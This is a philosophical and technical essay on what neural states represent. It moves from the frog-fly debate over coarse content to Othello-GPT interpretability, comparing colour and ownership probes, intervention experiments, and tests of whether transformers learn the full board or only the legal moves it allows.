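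Attempts to find a single answer tend towards one extreme or the other. If the state represents whatever its user needs for full success, as Millikan's theory suggests, the content becomes implausibly specific. In Neander's example, a male hoverfly chasing females can reproduce only with one that is fertile and will live long enough to lay eggs, so he would be misrepresenting if he chased one that a bat was about to eat. David Papineau tries to avoid this by considering only the job that the state's user performs by itself, which in the frog is to catch flying insects. Bergman asks why the job isn't to catch flying insects that aren't poisonous. Neander's own theory risks the opposite extreme, where the state represents only the pattern on the retina.

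Philosophers have long disagreed about which theory is right and about which answer a correct theory should give for the frog. Bergman argues that the best explanation for this disagreement is that the frog's state has no single content. The disagreement is suggestive at most, since people can disagree for a long time about questions that have answers, and they may have different aims. Collier argues that when a theory assigns several contents to one state, each can serve a different explanatory purpose. This view combines real contents with something like Egan's point about interests.

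A stronger argument is that a single answer would make no observable difference. Everyone in the dispute can agree on what excites the cell, what the frog does next and what nourished its ancestors, and that the frog will snap at a pellet. If there were a further fact that the state means "fly" and not "food", no experiment would reveal it. The coarse-content view explains everything the others do without assuming such a fact.

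Two papers resist this conclusion. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues that we may disagree about whether a neuron represents prey, a flying insect or a black dot, but are reluctant to call its content indeterminate. It warns that accepting indeterminacy would probably commit us to other implausible contents. *How Frogs See the World* proposes testing empirically which content fits the best scientific explanation of the animal's behaviour. By this test, the frog's content should include being small, dark and moving, but not being food. Evidence therefore bears on the question once we decide that content should explain behaviour, but a theorist who wants content to explain survival can accept the same evidence and still prefer "food".

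Coarse content still has limits. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) uses the term *indeterminacy profile* for the set of contents that a theory allows a state to have. He illustrates this with a crude theory on which a thought represents whatever helped to cause it. His thought that his mother is tall would then be about her height and also about the Christmas visit that led him to think of it, but not about Neil Armstrong walking on the moon. He had earlier compared this kind of indeterminacy with the vagueness of words such as "bald" and "heap", but here he concludes that the two are probably different phenomena.

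### What coarse content predicts

A rule that some philosophers use for vague words can make the view more exact. Under this rule, the frog's state is correct if every candidate in its profile is true, and mistaken if none is. If only some are true, there is no verdict. The table applies this rule to four occasions on which the state occurs.

| What is in front of the frog | Small dark moving thing? | Fly? | Food? | Verdict |
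|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| A small dark beetle that is crawling past and good to eat | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| A dark pellet moving on a wire | Yes | No | No | None |
| Nothing, because the cell fired by accident | No | No | No | Mistaken |

The frog should snap in all four cases. This prediction follows from what the cell does when it fires, so it doesn't require choosing among the candidates. Predicting whether a pale fly would excite the cell doesn't require choosing either, because that depends on the frog's eyes and nerves. But the view provides no answer to whether the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at the pellet, the case much of the dispute is about.

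Bergman accepts that even in a theory with coarse contents, representations must be capable of error, they must carry information about what they represent, and their contents must make sense of the behaviour they cause. The accidental firing shows that error remains possible, and the state does carry information about all three candidates. The last requirement is harder to meet because the candidates don't explain the behaviour equally directly. It makes sense for a hungry animal to snap at food, but snapping at a small dark thing makes sense only if such things are usually food.

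Bergman also argues that human beliefs need not have coarse content just because simple systems do, since beliefs take part in inferences that make their contents more definite. Similarly, if several later processes in a network used the same state in different ways, fewer candidates for what it represents might fit all of those uses.

### One direction and three labels

Suppose a researcher finds a direction w in Othello-GPT's activations for which w · x is high when the disc on d3 belongs to the player about to move and low otherwise. After Black opens with d3, it is White's turn, so w · x is low. If White replies with c3, the disc on d3 is still black, but it is now Black's turn, so w · x is high. A direction for "d3 is black" would be high both times. The label "d3 is black" is therefore false for this direction, whatever the researcher's purposes.

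At least three other labels fit the direction:

- d3 belongs to the player to move.
- The disc on d3 is the same colour as the next disc to be played.
- The list of moves so far is one that leaves d3 in the hands of the player to move.

On Egan's account, the mathematical content is the value of w · x. The theory proper also includes the correlation with ownership and the effects of w · x on later layers. The researcher can then choose a gloss. The ownership label is convenient for explaining how the network finds legal moves, because the rule for flipping discs is the same for both players. The list label may be better for explaining how the network could learn the distinction from lists alone. On the coarse-content view, all three labels belong to the state's indeterminacy profile, and anyone who insists on one of them claims too much.

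The researcher should expect the same result from an intervention whichever label they choose. Suppose that after the moves d3 and c3, the researcher changes the network's record of d3 from "mine" to "yours". If the network uses this record to work out legal moves, it should stop predicting b3 and start predicting c2 and d2.

The two views give different results when the recorded game no longer matches the physical board. Suppose two people are playing on a wooden board and entering their moves into the network. After White's c3, a bystander turns over the disc on d3 without telling anyone. The list of moves the network received hasn't changed, so it still marks d3 as "mine" and predicts b3, which is no longer legal on the wooden board. On the user-set view, the network's state is wrong if the players are using it to follow their game, but correct if a researcher is using it to study recorded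 games. On the coarse-content view, there is no verdict on whether the state is correct, because it matches the recorded game but not the disc on the board.

A defender of Shea's theory could reject both answers. The recorded positions determined which predictions training rewarded, and secret flips played no part in training. This is a reason to say that the state represents the recorded position, and that it is correct even though the disc on the table now shows white.

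## Othello-GPT's board: black and white, or mine and yours

Colour and ownership are the most closely related of the things Othello-GPT's states might represent, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out either from the other. Yet a direction in the network's activations can follow ownership without following colour. Does that mean the network represents ownership rather than colour, or do the two labels describe the same content in different forms?

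### The algebra of the two labellings

For any square, let c be +1 if it holds a black disc, −1 if it holds a white disc and 0 if it is empty. Let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Ownership, o, is +1 for "mine", −1 for "yours" and 0 for "empty", so

o = p · c.

Since p² = 1, multiplying both sides by p gives c = p · o. But working out a disc's colour from the label "mine" requires knowing p.

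The table applies both labellings to a game that opens with d3 and c3.

| Square | Colour after d3 | Ownership after d3 (White to move) | Colour after d3, c3 | Ownership after d3, c3 (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c3 | empty | empty | white | yours |
| d3 | black | yours | black | mine |
| d4 | black | yours | white | yours |
| d5 | black | yours | black | mine |
| e4 | black | yours | black | mine |
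| e5 | white | mine | white | yours |

White's move flips d4. Of the five discs already on the board, only d4 changes colour, but every disc except d4 changes its ownership label. Labelling discs by colour is therefore convenient for people with a real board, who only have to turn over the flipped discs. A transformer has no step that updates the finished board from the previous move, so it gains little from labels that stay the same between moves.

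Ownership makes it easier to find the legal moves. Let F be the rule that gives the legal moves for a pattern of "mine", "yours" and "empty". If the network stores ownership o, the legal moves are F(o) whichever player is to move. A network that stored colours c would have to combine them with the turn p and compute F(p · c).

### What linear probes can read

Li and colleagues labelled the squares by colour, and only their non-linear probes did well. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) took the same trained network and changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty". At the best layer, their linear probe correctly classified 99.6% of squares in 1,000 test games. A linear probe for colour never scored above 75.0%, while a non-linear one reached 98.7%.

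Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same contrast in a network they trained themselves. The table gives the percentage of squares their linear probes classified correctly at each layer.

| Layer | Colour | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
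| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

The algebra explains why the colour probes fail. Suppose the activations contain o along one direction and p along another. A linear probe chooses between black and white by the sign of a weighted sum, a·o + b·p + k, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. This gives four conditions, one for each combination of o and p.

| Player to move | Label | True colour | Requirement |
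|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black | a + b + k > 0 |
| White | yours | black | −a − b + k > 0 |
| Black | yours | white | −a + b + k < 0 |
| White | mine | white | a − b + k < 0 |

Adding the first two requirements gives k > 0, and adding the last two gives k < 0, so no weights can meet all four. This is the XOR problem, since a disc is white exactly when either White is to move or the disc is "yours", but not both.

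A weighted sum could still get three of the four cases right, well above chance. But researchers usually train probes to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the four cases are equally common, colour is uncorrelated with both ownership and the turn, and the loss is lowest when a, b and k are all zero. The trained probe then gives black and white equal probability. If the researcher kept only the positions with Black to move, c would equal o and the same kind of probe would succeed.

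A rough calculation, which comes from none of these papers, shows that this fits the score of about 75%. Let e be the share of squares that are empty. A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc should score

e + (1 − e)/2 = (1 + e)/2.

On average, about half the squares are empty over a whole game, which gives 75% accuracy. The guesses may be slightly better than chance, because the player who has just moved tends to hold more discs.

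Another result from Nanda and colleagues supports this explanation. They found that a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the network's first attention heads and 98.9% just after them. The linear colour probe's score rose from 62.2% at the earliest point they tested to 74.8% at the next and then hardly changed, as we would expect if the colour probe learned only which squares were occupied.

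A non-linear probe can avoid the problem because, for all three states of a square,

c = |o + p| − 1.

A probe with one hidden layer needs only two units per square to compute the absolute value, so the non-linear colour probes could have computed colour from ownership and the turn. Their success is therefore weak evidence that the network stores colour. If the network had instead stored c and p along separate directions, a linear probe would have recovered colour but not ownership.

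Nanda and colleagues warn against reading too much into the word "linear". They imagine a network that computes the force of gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher could call this a linear representation of squared distance or a non-linear representation of distance. Each distance has exactly one square, so copying the neuron's value from one run to another has the same effect under either description. The conversion between colour and ownership, however, depends on whose turn it is, so experimenters can vary the turn to try to distinguish the two descriptions.

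### Edits that leave the turn alone

To test whether the network uses the ownership directions, Nanda and colleagues added one of them to the activations at every layer:

x′ = x + αw.

Here w is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α sets the size of the change. They scored 1,000 cases as Li and colleagues did, by counting wrong and missing moves on the altered board.

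| Edit | No intervention | Non-linear method of Li and colleagues | Adding an ownership direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

These results show that the network's predictions depend on the states the probes read. But, as with the edits by Li and colleagues, no single edit of this kind can show whether those states represent colour or ownership. Since p is fixed within a position, changing colour by Δc also changes ownership by Δo = p · Δc. The two methods could therefore leave almost the same number of errors even though one used a colour probe and the other an ownership probe.

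The average over many edits is slightly more informative. The direction for "mine" is the same whoever is to move, so adding it should make a disc white on White's turns and black on Black's. A direction for "black" would push the disc the wrong way half the time. The low error rate is therefore evidence for ownership over colour, provided the 1,000 cases include plenty of turns for each player. Separate results for Black and White would make this much clearer.

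Attention also seems to depend on which player is about to move. Nanda and colleagues found some heads that attend only to that player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. Because the turn alternates, such a head switches between odd- and even-numbered moves at every step, whereas a head that tracked Black's moves would always attend to the odd-numbered ones. In the network trained by Hazineh and colleagues, "mine" and "theirs" heads made up about three quarters of the attention heads in layer 2 and nearly all in layers 3 and 4.

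This evidence is indirect, because these heads track who placed a disc, not who owns it now. After d3 and c3, for example, a head that follows Black's moves picks out d3 but doesn't show that White has flipped d4. Other parts of the network have to compute the flips.

### Edits that cross the turn

A better test copies the record of a square between positions with different players to move. The version described earlier copies the record of d4 from the position after d3, c3 into the position after d3 alone. If the record stores ownership, this should not change the legal moves the network predicts, but an edit that did nothing would give the same result.

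Copying the record of d3 instead avoids this problem. The disc is black in both positions but is "mine" after d3, c3 and "yours" after d3. If the record represents colour, copying it should leave the predictions at c3, c5 and e3. If it represents ownership, the network should treat d3 as White's disc and also predict d6 and f5. Each hypothesis predicts a change in exactly one of the two tests, so together the tests could distinguish either hypothesis from an ineffective edit.

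*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) comes close to such a test. Baldwin trained a network of the same design on 5 million random games and found that a linear probe could read whose turn it was with more than 99% accuracy. He then reversed this turn signal in an early layer. The ownership record did not change immediately, but over the next few layers most of it switched to the other player's perspective. In one example, the network predicted nearly the right set of moves for that player, plus two illegal ones.

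If the network stored colours and multiplied them by the turn later, reversing the turn should have swapped the owner of every disc. The errors in the rebuilt board suggest that the network uses the turn throughout its calculation of who owns each disc. But the edit may have left traces of the real turn in the activations, which could also have caused the errors.

Baldwin also replaced whole boards. He took a pattern of "mine", "theirs" and "empty" from another game, used the probe in reverse to generate activations for it, and overwrote all the activations at that point in the network. The new activations contained no separate record of the turn, yet when he replaced them in the middle layers, the network still clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. We would expect this if the later layers compute F(o). But those layers could still have obtained the turn by attending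 to earlier moves, so the result does not exclude F(p · c).

He ran about 28,000 of these replacements, using every combination of partial sequences from pairs of games. Many presumably crossed from one player's turn to the other's. Comparing those with replacements that kept the same player to move would come close to the test we need. If the network relied on colour and took the turn from the original game, the replacements that crossed turns should have failed badly.

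### When a player has to pass

Nanda and colleagues assigned "mine" and "yours" by counting moves, treating Black's discs as "mine" at odd steps and White's as "mine" at even steps. This works as long as the players alternate, but a player without a legal move must pass. Unless the list of moves includes the pass, it has two moves in a row by the same player, and the count no longer shows whose turn it is.

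Let q be whose turn it would be if nobody ever passed. The probes learned to predict q · c, whereas true ownership is p · c. The two agree until the first pass, have opposite signs for every disc until the second, and then agree again. They are therefore different candidates for what the network represents, since only p · c is defined by the player who is really to move.

The paper does not mention passes, and Hazineh and colleagues also tie the player to the length of the list, although they do state the rule about passing. If the network stored true ownership, a probe that read it perfectly would disagree with the odd-and-even labels on every disc after a single pass. Passes mostly happen late in the game, when nearly every square is occupied, so a total error of 0.4% would allow such steps to make up only about one in 200, or roughly one step in every four games. This is another rough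 calculation that assumes the scores cover whole games. If a count showed that these steps were more common, the network could not be storing true ownership.

Mislabelled positions might also help explain why Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate near the end of the game. The researchers suggest that the network may not need the whole board by then, or may have trouble computing it. They could distinguish mislabelling from these two explanations by scoring the steps after a pass with both sets of labels.

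Baldwin avoids the problem by labelling the discs according to whose turn it actually is, and his probes exceed 97% accuracy in the later layers. The lower figure isn't evidence against true ownership, because his network was trained on different data. His vocabulary includes a token for passing, which would keep the move count consistent with whose turn it is if the token appeared in the move lists. But he describes passes as leaving one colour with two moves in a row, which suggests that the lists omitted the token.

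Whatever the board record contains, the network's predictions must depend on whose turn it actually is. After a pass, a network that relied on strict alternation would predict moves for the wrong player. *From States to Dynamics* counts moves that would be legal only for the other player as a separate kind of violation, and finds that linear probes can distinguish them from other illegal moves. The total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game but reaches only 7.1% at move 58. If confusion about passes causes part of this rise, wrong-player violations should be concentrated just after passes.

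### Other games and newer probes

Later work has extended the finding about the board, though it has not always compared colour with ownership. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) report in *MetaOthello* that Yuan and Søgaard replicated the finding in 2025 across different architectures and training setups. This makes it less likely that the board record is a quirk of one network, but finding a board in more models does not show whether they label it by colour or by ownership.

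Chawla and colleagues trained networks on games with altered rules. In one game, a move flips only the outermost two of the discs it catches. In another, a player may move next to any of their own discs, and caught discs disappear. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked in every game. When one network had learned both ordinary Othello and a variant, directions from the probe for one game could also change the network's predictions in the other.

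All these rules treat the players alike, so ownership is a convenient way to represent the board under any of them. A game with different rules for Black and White would be a more demanding test. If Black could flip discs only along rows and White only along columns, for example, the pattern of ownership would no longer determine the legal moves. The network would also have to use the turn or the colours.

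Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on two versions of ordinary Othello that differed only in which token named which square. The ownership directions for the two versions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. After the best rotation at each layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. A rotation does not change what linear probes can read, because any weighted sum of the original activations is also a weighted sum of the rotated ones. The network's records of the board in the two versions therefore differ much less than a record of colour would differ from a record of ownership. Converting colour to ownership means flipping every disc's label on one player's turns, which no rotation can do.

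Chawla and colleagues cite Adam Karvonen's 2024 work on chess-playing language models as a parallel to the Othello results, but Karvonen probed the board only when White was to move. On White's turns, every white piece is "mine" and every black piece is "yours", so the two labellings agree in every example. We therefore can't determine from such a probe's accuracy, however high, whether it reads colour or ownership.

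Testing the same probe on Black's turns would help show whether it reads colour or ownership. A probe that reads colour should still work, while one that reads ownership should label white pieces as black and black pieces as white. The answer for chess might differ from the one for Othello, because White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down it. Swapping the colours and the turn leaves the legal moves unchanged in Othello, but in chess one must also reflect the board, so a chess network has more reason to keep track of colour.

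The newest probes look for structure that different squares share. An ordinary linear probe learns 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead trained a probe with one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. The probe computes a matrix B from the activations by a linear map and scores each combination of square s and state k as

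r_s · (B f_k).

This probe used 52 numbers for each square and two for each state. It was 99% accurate with 57.5% as many parameters as the ordinary probe. Edits based on it left almost no errors, even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once. However, they tried a range of edit strengths for each case.

The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. This fell to 24% when Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same positions. The layout therefore comes partly from the network, not just from the probe's design. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network represents the board in this factored form.

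They call the three states "colours" for simplicity, but label them "current", "opponent" and "empty", again according to whether the step is odd or even. The results therefore add evidence for an ownership record but don't test it against a colour record. They do show that the two formats are closely related, because all the squares share the same vectors for "current" and "opponent". Swapping those two vectors whenever White is to move would turn the whole probe into a probe for colour. But the swap depends on whose turn it is, so no fixed linear probe can include it.

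### What each view concludes

On the structural view, these experiments do not settle whether the network represents colour or ownership, because the two descriptions are isomorphic once each includes whose turn it is, and the network's activations contain enough information for either. A defender of the view could argue that distances between activation patterns favour ownership. If two positions have the same pattern of "mine" and "yours" but different players to move, every disc differs in colour, yet the activations have the same values along the ownership directions, so distances along those directions follow ownership. But this argument requires knowing which activation pattern belongs to which position, and that knowledge comes from the lists of moves, not from the structure alone.

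Shea's theory favours ownership for the individual directions. It requires at least that a vehicle make its content more likely. A high reading on the ownership direction for d3 makes "mine" much more likely, but it leaves "black" about as likely as before if each player is to move in half the positions. The network's success also favours ownership, even though colour and ownership determine each other once we know the turn. The network uses the same direction on both players' turns, and the direction's match with ownership explains the correct predictions on both. A defender of colour could treat the direction and the turn signal as a single vehicle that carries information about colour, but that information would add nothing to the explanation, because the pattern of ownership already determines the legal moves.

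The computational view also favours ownership, though it is less clear whose. Later layers respond to the ownership directions, and Baldwin's replacements suggest that these directions are nearly enough to produce legal moves. Being able to read the board from a network would not be enough to support this conclusion, since Hazineh and colleagues could read it linearly from a one-layer network but found that the network did not use that record to choose moves. Copying board records from one turn to another would test the ownership interpretation more directly, and examining the steps after a pass would show whether the network tracks whose turn it really is or the number of moves played.

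On this view, whether colour and ownership are different contents depends on how much of the network's activity we treat as the representation. A single direction can represent ownership without representing colour. The whole pattern of activations at a given move also includes whose turn it is, so it conveys both the colour and the ownership of every disc, and calling either one its real content would be misleading.

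Egan's account and the coarse-content view both rule out "black" as a label for an ownership direction, as in the earlier example of d3. On Egan's account, someone discussing a single position may still describe the network's record by colour, because readers can picture a black disc more easily than one that belongs to whoever moves next. On the coarse-content view, no game can separate "mine" from "the same colour as the next disc to be played", because the next disc always has the colour of the player whose turn it really is.

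## Othello-GPT's board: the position, or the moves it allows

Once we know whose turn it is, colour and ownership carry the same information, but the set of legal moves doesn't determine the board, because many positions allow the same moves. For example, White's legal moves are c3, c5 and e3 whether Black opens with d3 or c4. A network could therefore predict every legal move correctly from internal states that don't distinguish between such positions.

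The usual intervention score can't detect this kind of merging, because an edit meant to remove the disc on d3 would get a perfect score even if it had no effect.

The *next-token partition* groups together all states with the same set of legal next tokens. Chawla and colleagues define a game by its starting board, a validation rule V that gives the legal moves on a board, and an update rule U that gives the board after a move. Two boards are in the same group when V(B₁) = V(B₂). The partition leaves out U, so two boards in the same group may have different legal moves one step later.

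### Five places on a line

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies the same difference in a much simpler world. An agent starts at place 1 on a line of five places. At each step it moves left, stays or moves right, and a network's only input is the sequence of these moves, each written as a token. Staying is always legal. The table shows which other moves are legal from each place.

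| Place | Left | Right | Left twice | Right twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Places 2, 3 and 4 are the same if we consider only the next token, so the next-token partition is {1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5}. Looking two tokens ahead separates all five places. For example, an agent can go left twice from place 3 but not from place 2.

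### Positions that allow the same continuations

Mathematicians have a standard way of deciding which states a list of tokens requires. Call two lists s₁ and s₂ equivalent if, for every possible continuation x,

s₁ followed by x is legal if and only if s₂ followed by x is legal.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, concerns machines with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for which state each token leads to. It shows that the smallest such machine for a language has exactly one state for each class of equivalent lists. On the line, these classes are the five places. In Othello, d3 and c4 belong to different classes even though White has the same replies to both, because "c3, b3" can follow d3 but not c4.

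Different boards can allow exactly the same sequences of later moves. No moves can follow a full board, so all full boards are equivalent in this respect, whoever has won. Near the end of a game, many differences in colour can no longer affect which moves will be legal. Swapping the colour of every disc and whose turn it is also leaves every continuation unchanged. A network could therefore predict all legal continuations perfectly without distinguishing every board, although it would need to distinguish many more positions than it would to predict only the legal next moves.

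In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test networks by their predictions alone. They proved that a network that gets the legal next tokens right after every list also gets all longer continuations right. Getting the next tokens right almost every time guarantees much less. In their version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh suggests a legal move in more than 99% of states without keeping any record of the discs.

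They therefore ran two tests that look further ahead. The *compression* test takes two lists that lead to the same board and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes lists that lead to different boards and checks whether the network accepts the continuations that separate them, meaning those that are legal from one board but not the other. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above 1%. Distinction is scored by precision, the share of the network's separating continuations that are correct, and recall, the share of the true separating continuations that the network identifies. The table gives the results for the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, where 1 is perfect.

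| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games passes almost perfectly. The championship network's poor result is harder to interpret, because that network learned to predict experts' moves. It may give a legal but bad move a probability below 1% even if it hasn't confused any boards. A second experiment suggests this explains at most part of the result. When Vafa and colleagues replaced about one in ten of each network's moves with a random legal one, the championship network completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games.

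The tests can also expose failures that a probe misses. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on directions for random walks through Manhattan, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from its activations 99% of the time. The network always treated two routes to the same state alike when they looked only one token ahead, but it did so for only half of the states over longer continuations.

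### What a transformer has to keep

The good result on random Othello games seems to favour the board over the next-token partition, though this depends on the kind of network. A recurrent network carries forward only its current state. If it merged places 2, 3 and 4 on the line, then after one step left it couldn't tell whether another step left was legal. To predict well, it must distinguish the places before the difference affects which moves are legal.

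A transformer can read the whole list again at every step. On the line, it can work out the current place as

1 + (number of moves right) − (number of moves left).

A transformer that counts moves could then reduce the result to one of the three groups and still predict correctly at the next step by counting again. In the same way, Othello-GPT could pass both tests even if its state after d3 were the same as its state after c4. Beckmann and Queloz take the evidence to show that Othello-GPT maintains an internal representation of the board, but "maintains" fits a recurrent network better. The transformer that counts moves still computes the exact place, even if its last layers keep only the group. Othello-GPT may therefore represent the position in some layers and only the moves it allows in others.

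Whether training gives a transformer any reason to record details it doesn't yet need is a separate matter. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call a feature useless at a given step if an optimal predictor of the next token could do without it. After Black's d3, the disc on d3 is useless in this sense. They identify three ways in which training can shape the network's record of such a disc:

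- *Direct learning*: the record affects the prediction of the next move.
- *Pre-caching*: attention heads at later moves read the record, so it affects later predictions.
- *Circuit sharing*: the network uses the same weights at every move, so weights that it learned because they help elsewhere also produce a record here.

They trained their own Othello transformer twice with the same random seed and data. The first run produced a finished network and the directions that linear probes use to read each square. During the second run, they measured how far each kind of training signal pushed the network towards its final values along those directions. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total influence, where positive numbers mean a push towards the final values.

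| Training signal | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Unlike the other two signals, predicting the next move had no clear effect on how the network learned to record the useless squares. Linear probes read these squares better than chance but less accurately than the useful ones, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The network's states therefore distinguish more positions than next-move prediction requires, but they don't record the whole board with full accuracy. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) also reports features in OthelloGPT related to the stability of discs, which matters for long-term play.

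Editing the stored record could show whether the network uses it at later moves. Suppose a researcher edits the activations at Black's first move so that d3 appears empty, leaves the tokens alone, and then gives the network White's reply, c3. If the network relies on the edited record, it should predict c4, d3, e6 and f5 for Black. If it recomputes the board from the tokens, it should predict b3, c4, e6 and f5. The result could also fall between these, since the network may use both.

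### Teaching the network new tasks

The 2025 paper by Vafa and colleagues approaches the problem by examining how a network generalises when it learns something new. Their *inductive bias probe* doesn't read the activations. For Othello, it works as follows:

1. Choose a way of sorting move lists into states, such as by the board they lead to.
2. Give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random, so that all lists leading to the same board get the same label.
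3. Train a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples, and record its predictions for other lists.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of lists across all the copies.

If the network generalises according to the board, a label it learns for one list should carry over to every other list that leads to the same board. It should not carry over systematically to different boards. The probe has a measure for each of these expectations. Let m_D(x) be the prediction for list x after training on the set of labels D. *Respecting state* is

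P(m_D(x₁) = m_D(x₂), given that x₁ and x₂ lead to the same board),

and *distinguishing state* is

1 − P(m_D(x₁) = m_D(x₂), given that x₁ and x₂ lead to different boards).

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of a network with no relevant information. Both measures are necessary because a network that predicted 1 for every list would respect state perfectly without distinguishing any states. The probe depends only on which lists count as the same state, so labelling the board by ownership instead of colour would not change the result.

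They applied the probe to a 12-layer transformer they had trained on Othello games, whose top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.703 for respecting state and 0.624 for distinguishing state. They then split the pairs of different boards by whether both boards had the same legal moves. The network's score for distinguishing state was 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. The four other kinds of network they tested also distinguished boards less well when the legal moves were the same. When they trained networks to output the whole board, even incorrect boards often had the correct legal moves. They concluded that the networks were biased towards grouping boards by their legal next moves, and often recovered just enough of the board to find those moves.

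The difference between 0.458 and 0.625 is evidence that legal moves affect how the network generalises, but shared legal moves explain little of its overall failure to distinguish boards. The score for all pairs of different boards is 0.624, almost the same as for pairs with different legal moves. If the overall score is an average over pairs, only about one pair in a hundred can have had the same legal moves. By this rough calculation, which the paper does not make, nearly all the failures involved boards with different legal moves.

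Boards with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common than other pairs of boards do. If so, a network that generalised from one board to similar boards would produce the same pattern. The line has this problem too, because places 2, 3 and 4 are closer together on average than places from different groups. Comparing pairs of boards that differ by the same number of discs would help separate the two explanations.

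The results also show nothing about the middle or end of the game, because all the test lists came from 210 openings of ten moves. Vafa and colleagues built these openings by reordering the moves that lead to one common board, so that a network couldn't recognise matching boards just by checking whether two lists contained the same moves.

A transformer with no training on Othello also scored higher than the trained network for distinguishing boards (0.843 compared with 0.624) and about the same for respecting state (0.708 compared with 0.703). A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network has learned more about the board. The scores also depend on the number of labelled examples. With 500 instead of 100, the trained network's score for distinguishing boards rose to 0.853, while its score for respecting state fell to 0.578. Part of the problem may be that random labels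 don't show what the output should be for unlabelled boards. A network that recognised every board but gave all the unlabelled ones the same answer would score badly for distinguishing them.

Results on other tasks give more support to the view that the network represents the board. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to report whether black or white discs were in the majority, which the legal moves alone don't determine. A transformer that started from random weights reached 75.4% accuracy, while one that had first learned to predict moves reached 95.6%. On a task that asked whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, the same prior training raised accuracy from 85.5% to 96.5%. Learning to predict moves therefore gave the network something useful about the discs beyond the legal moves. It may have been a representation of the complete board, a representation of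 part of it, or a set of computations that further training could easily turn into a board representation.

### Moves before the board

If the network always worked out legal moves from a fully computed board, the board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this in the network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games. They used their ownership probes to find the first layer at which all 64 squares were correct, and they applied the network's final prediction step to each earlier layer to find when the moves were correct.

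From about move 30, the correct moves often appeared before the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained when only 90% of the squares had to be right, and also when only the squares that make each legal move possible had to be right. The second check matters more, because an incomplete board could otherwise have contained everything the network needed.

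Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler methods may work late in the game, when there are fewer empty squares and each is more likely to be a legal move. A network might do well by checking whether an empty square has certain discs around it, without tracing every line. The growing number of discs whose colour can no longer affect any later move may also help to explain why their probes become less accurate towards the end.

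But the network still uses the board. When the researchers edited discs in 1,000 positions after move 30, the predicted moves had an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edits. They propose that the network has several routes to the legal moves, or that early layers make a simple guess that later layers correct using the board. Either explanation fits both results. The order in which two answers become readable doesn't show which one the final prediction depends on, but the edits show that it depends at least partly on the record of the discs.

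### Many small rules

Two studies looked for the rules that connect this record to the predictions. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) argues that the network probably relies on many independent rules for small parts of the board rather than one compact procedure. Some of these rules help build the record of the board. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just placed a disc on a4 and b4 and c4 are already occupied. It then pushes the record of b4, c4 and d4 towards "yours". This is often right because a legal move on a4 may have trapped the discs along that row. When it is wrong, later layers correct the mistake.

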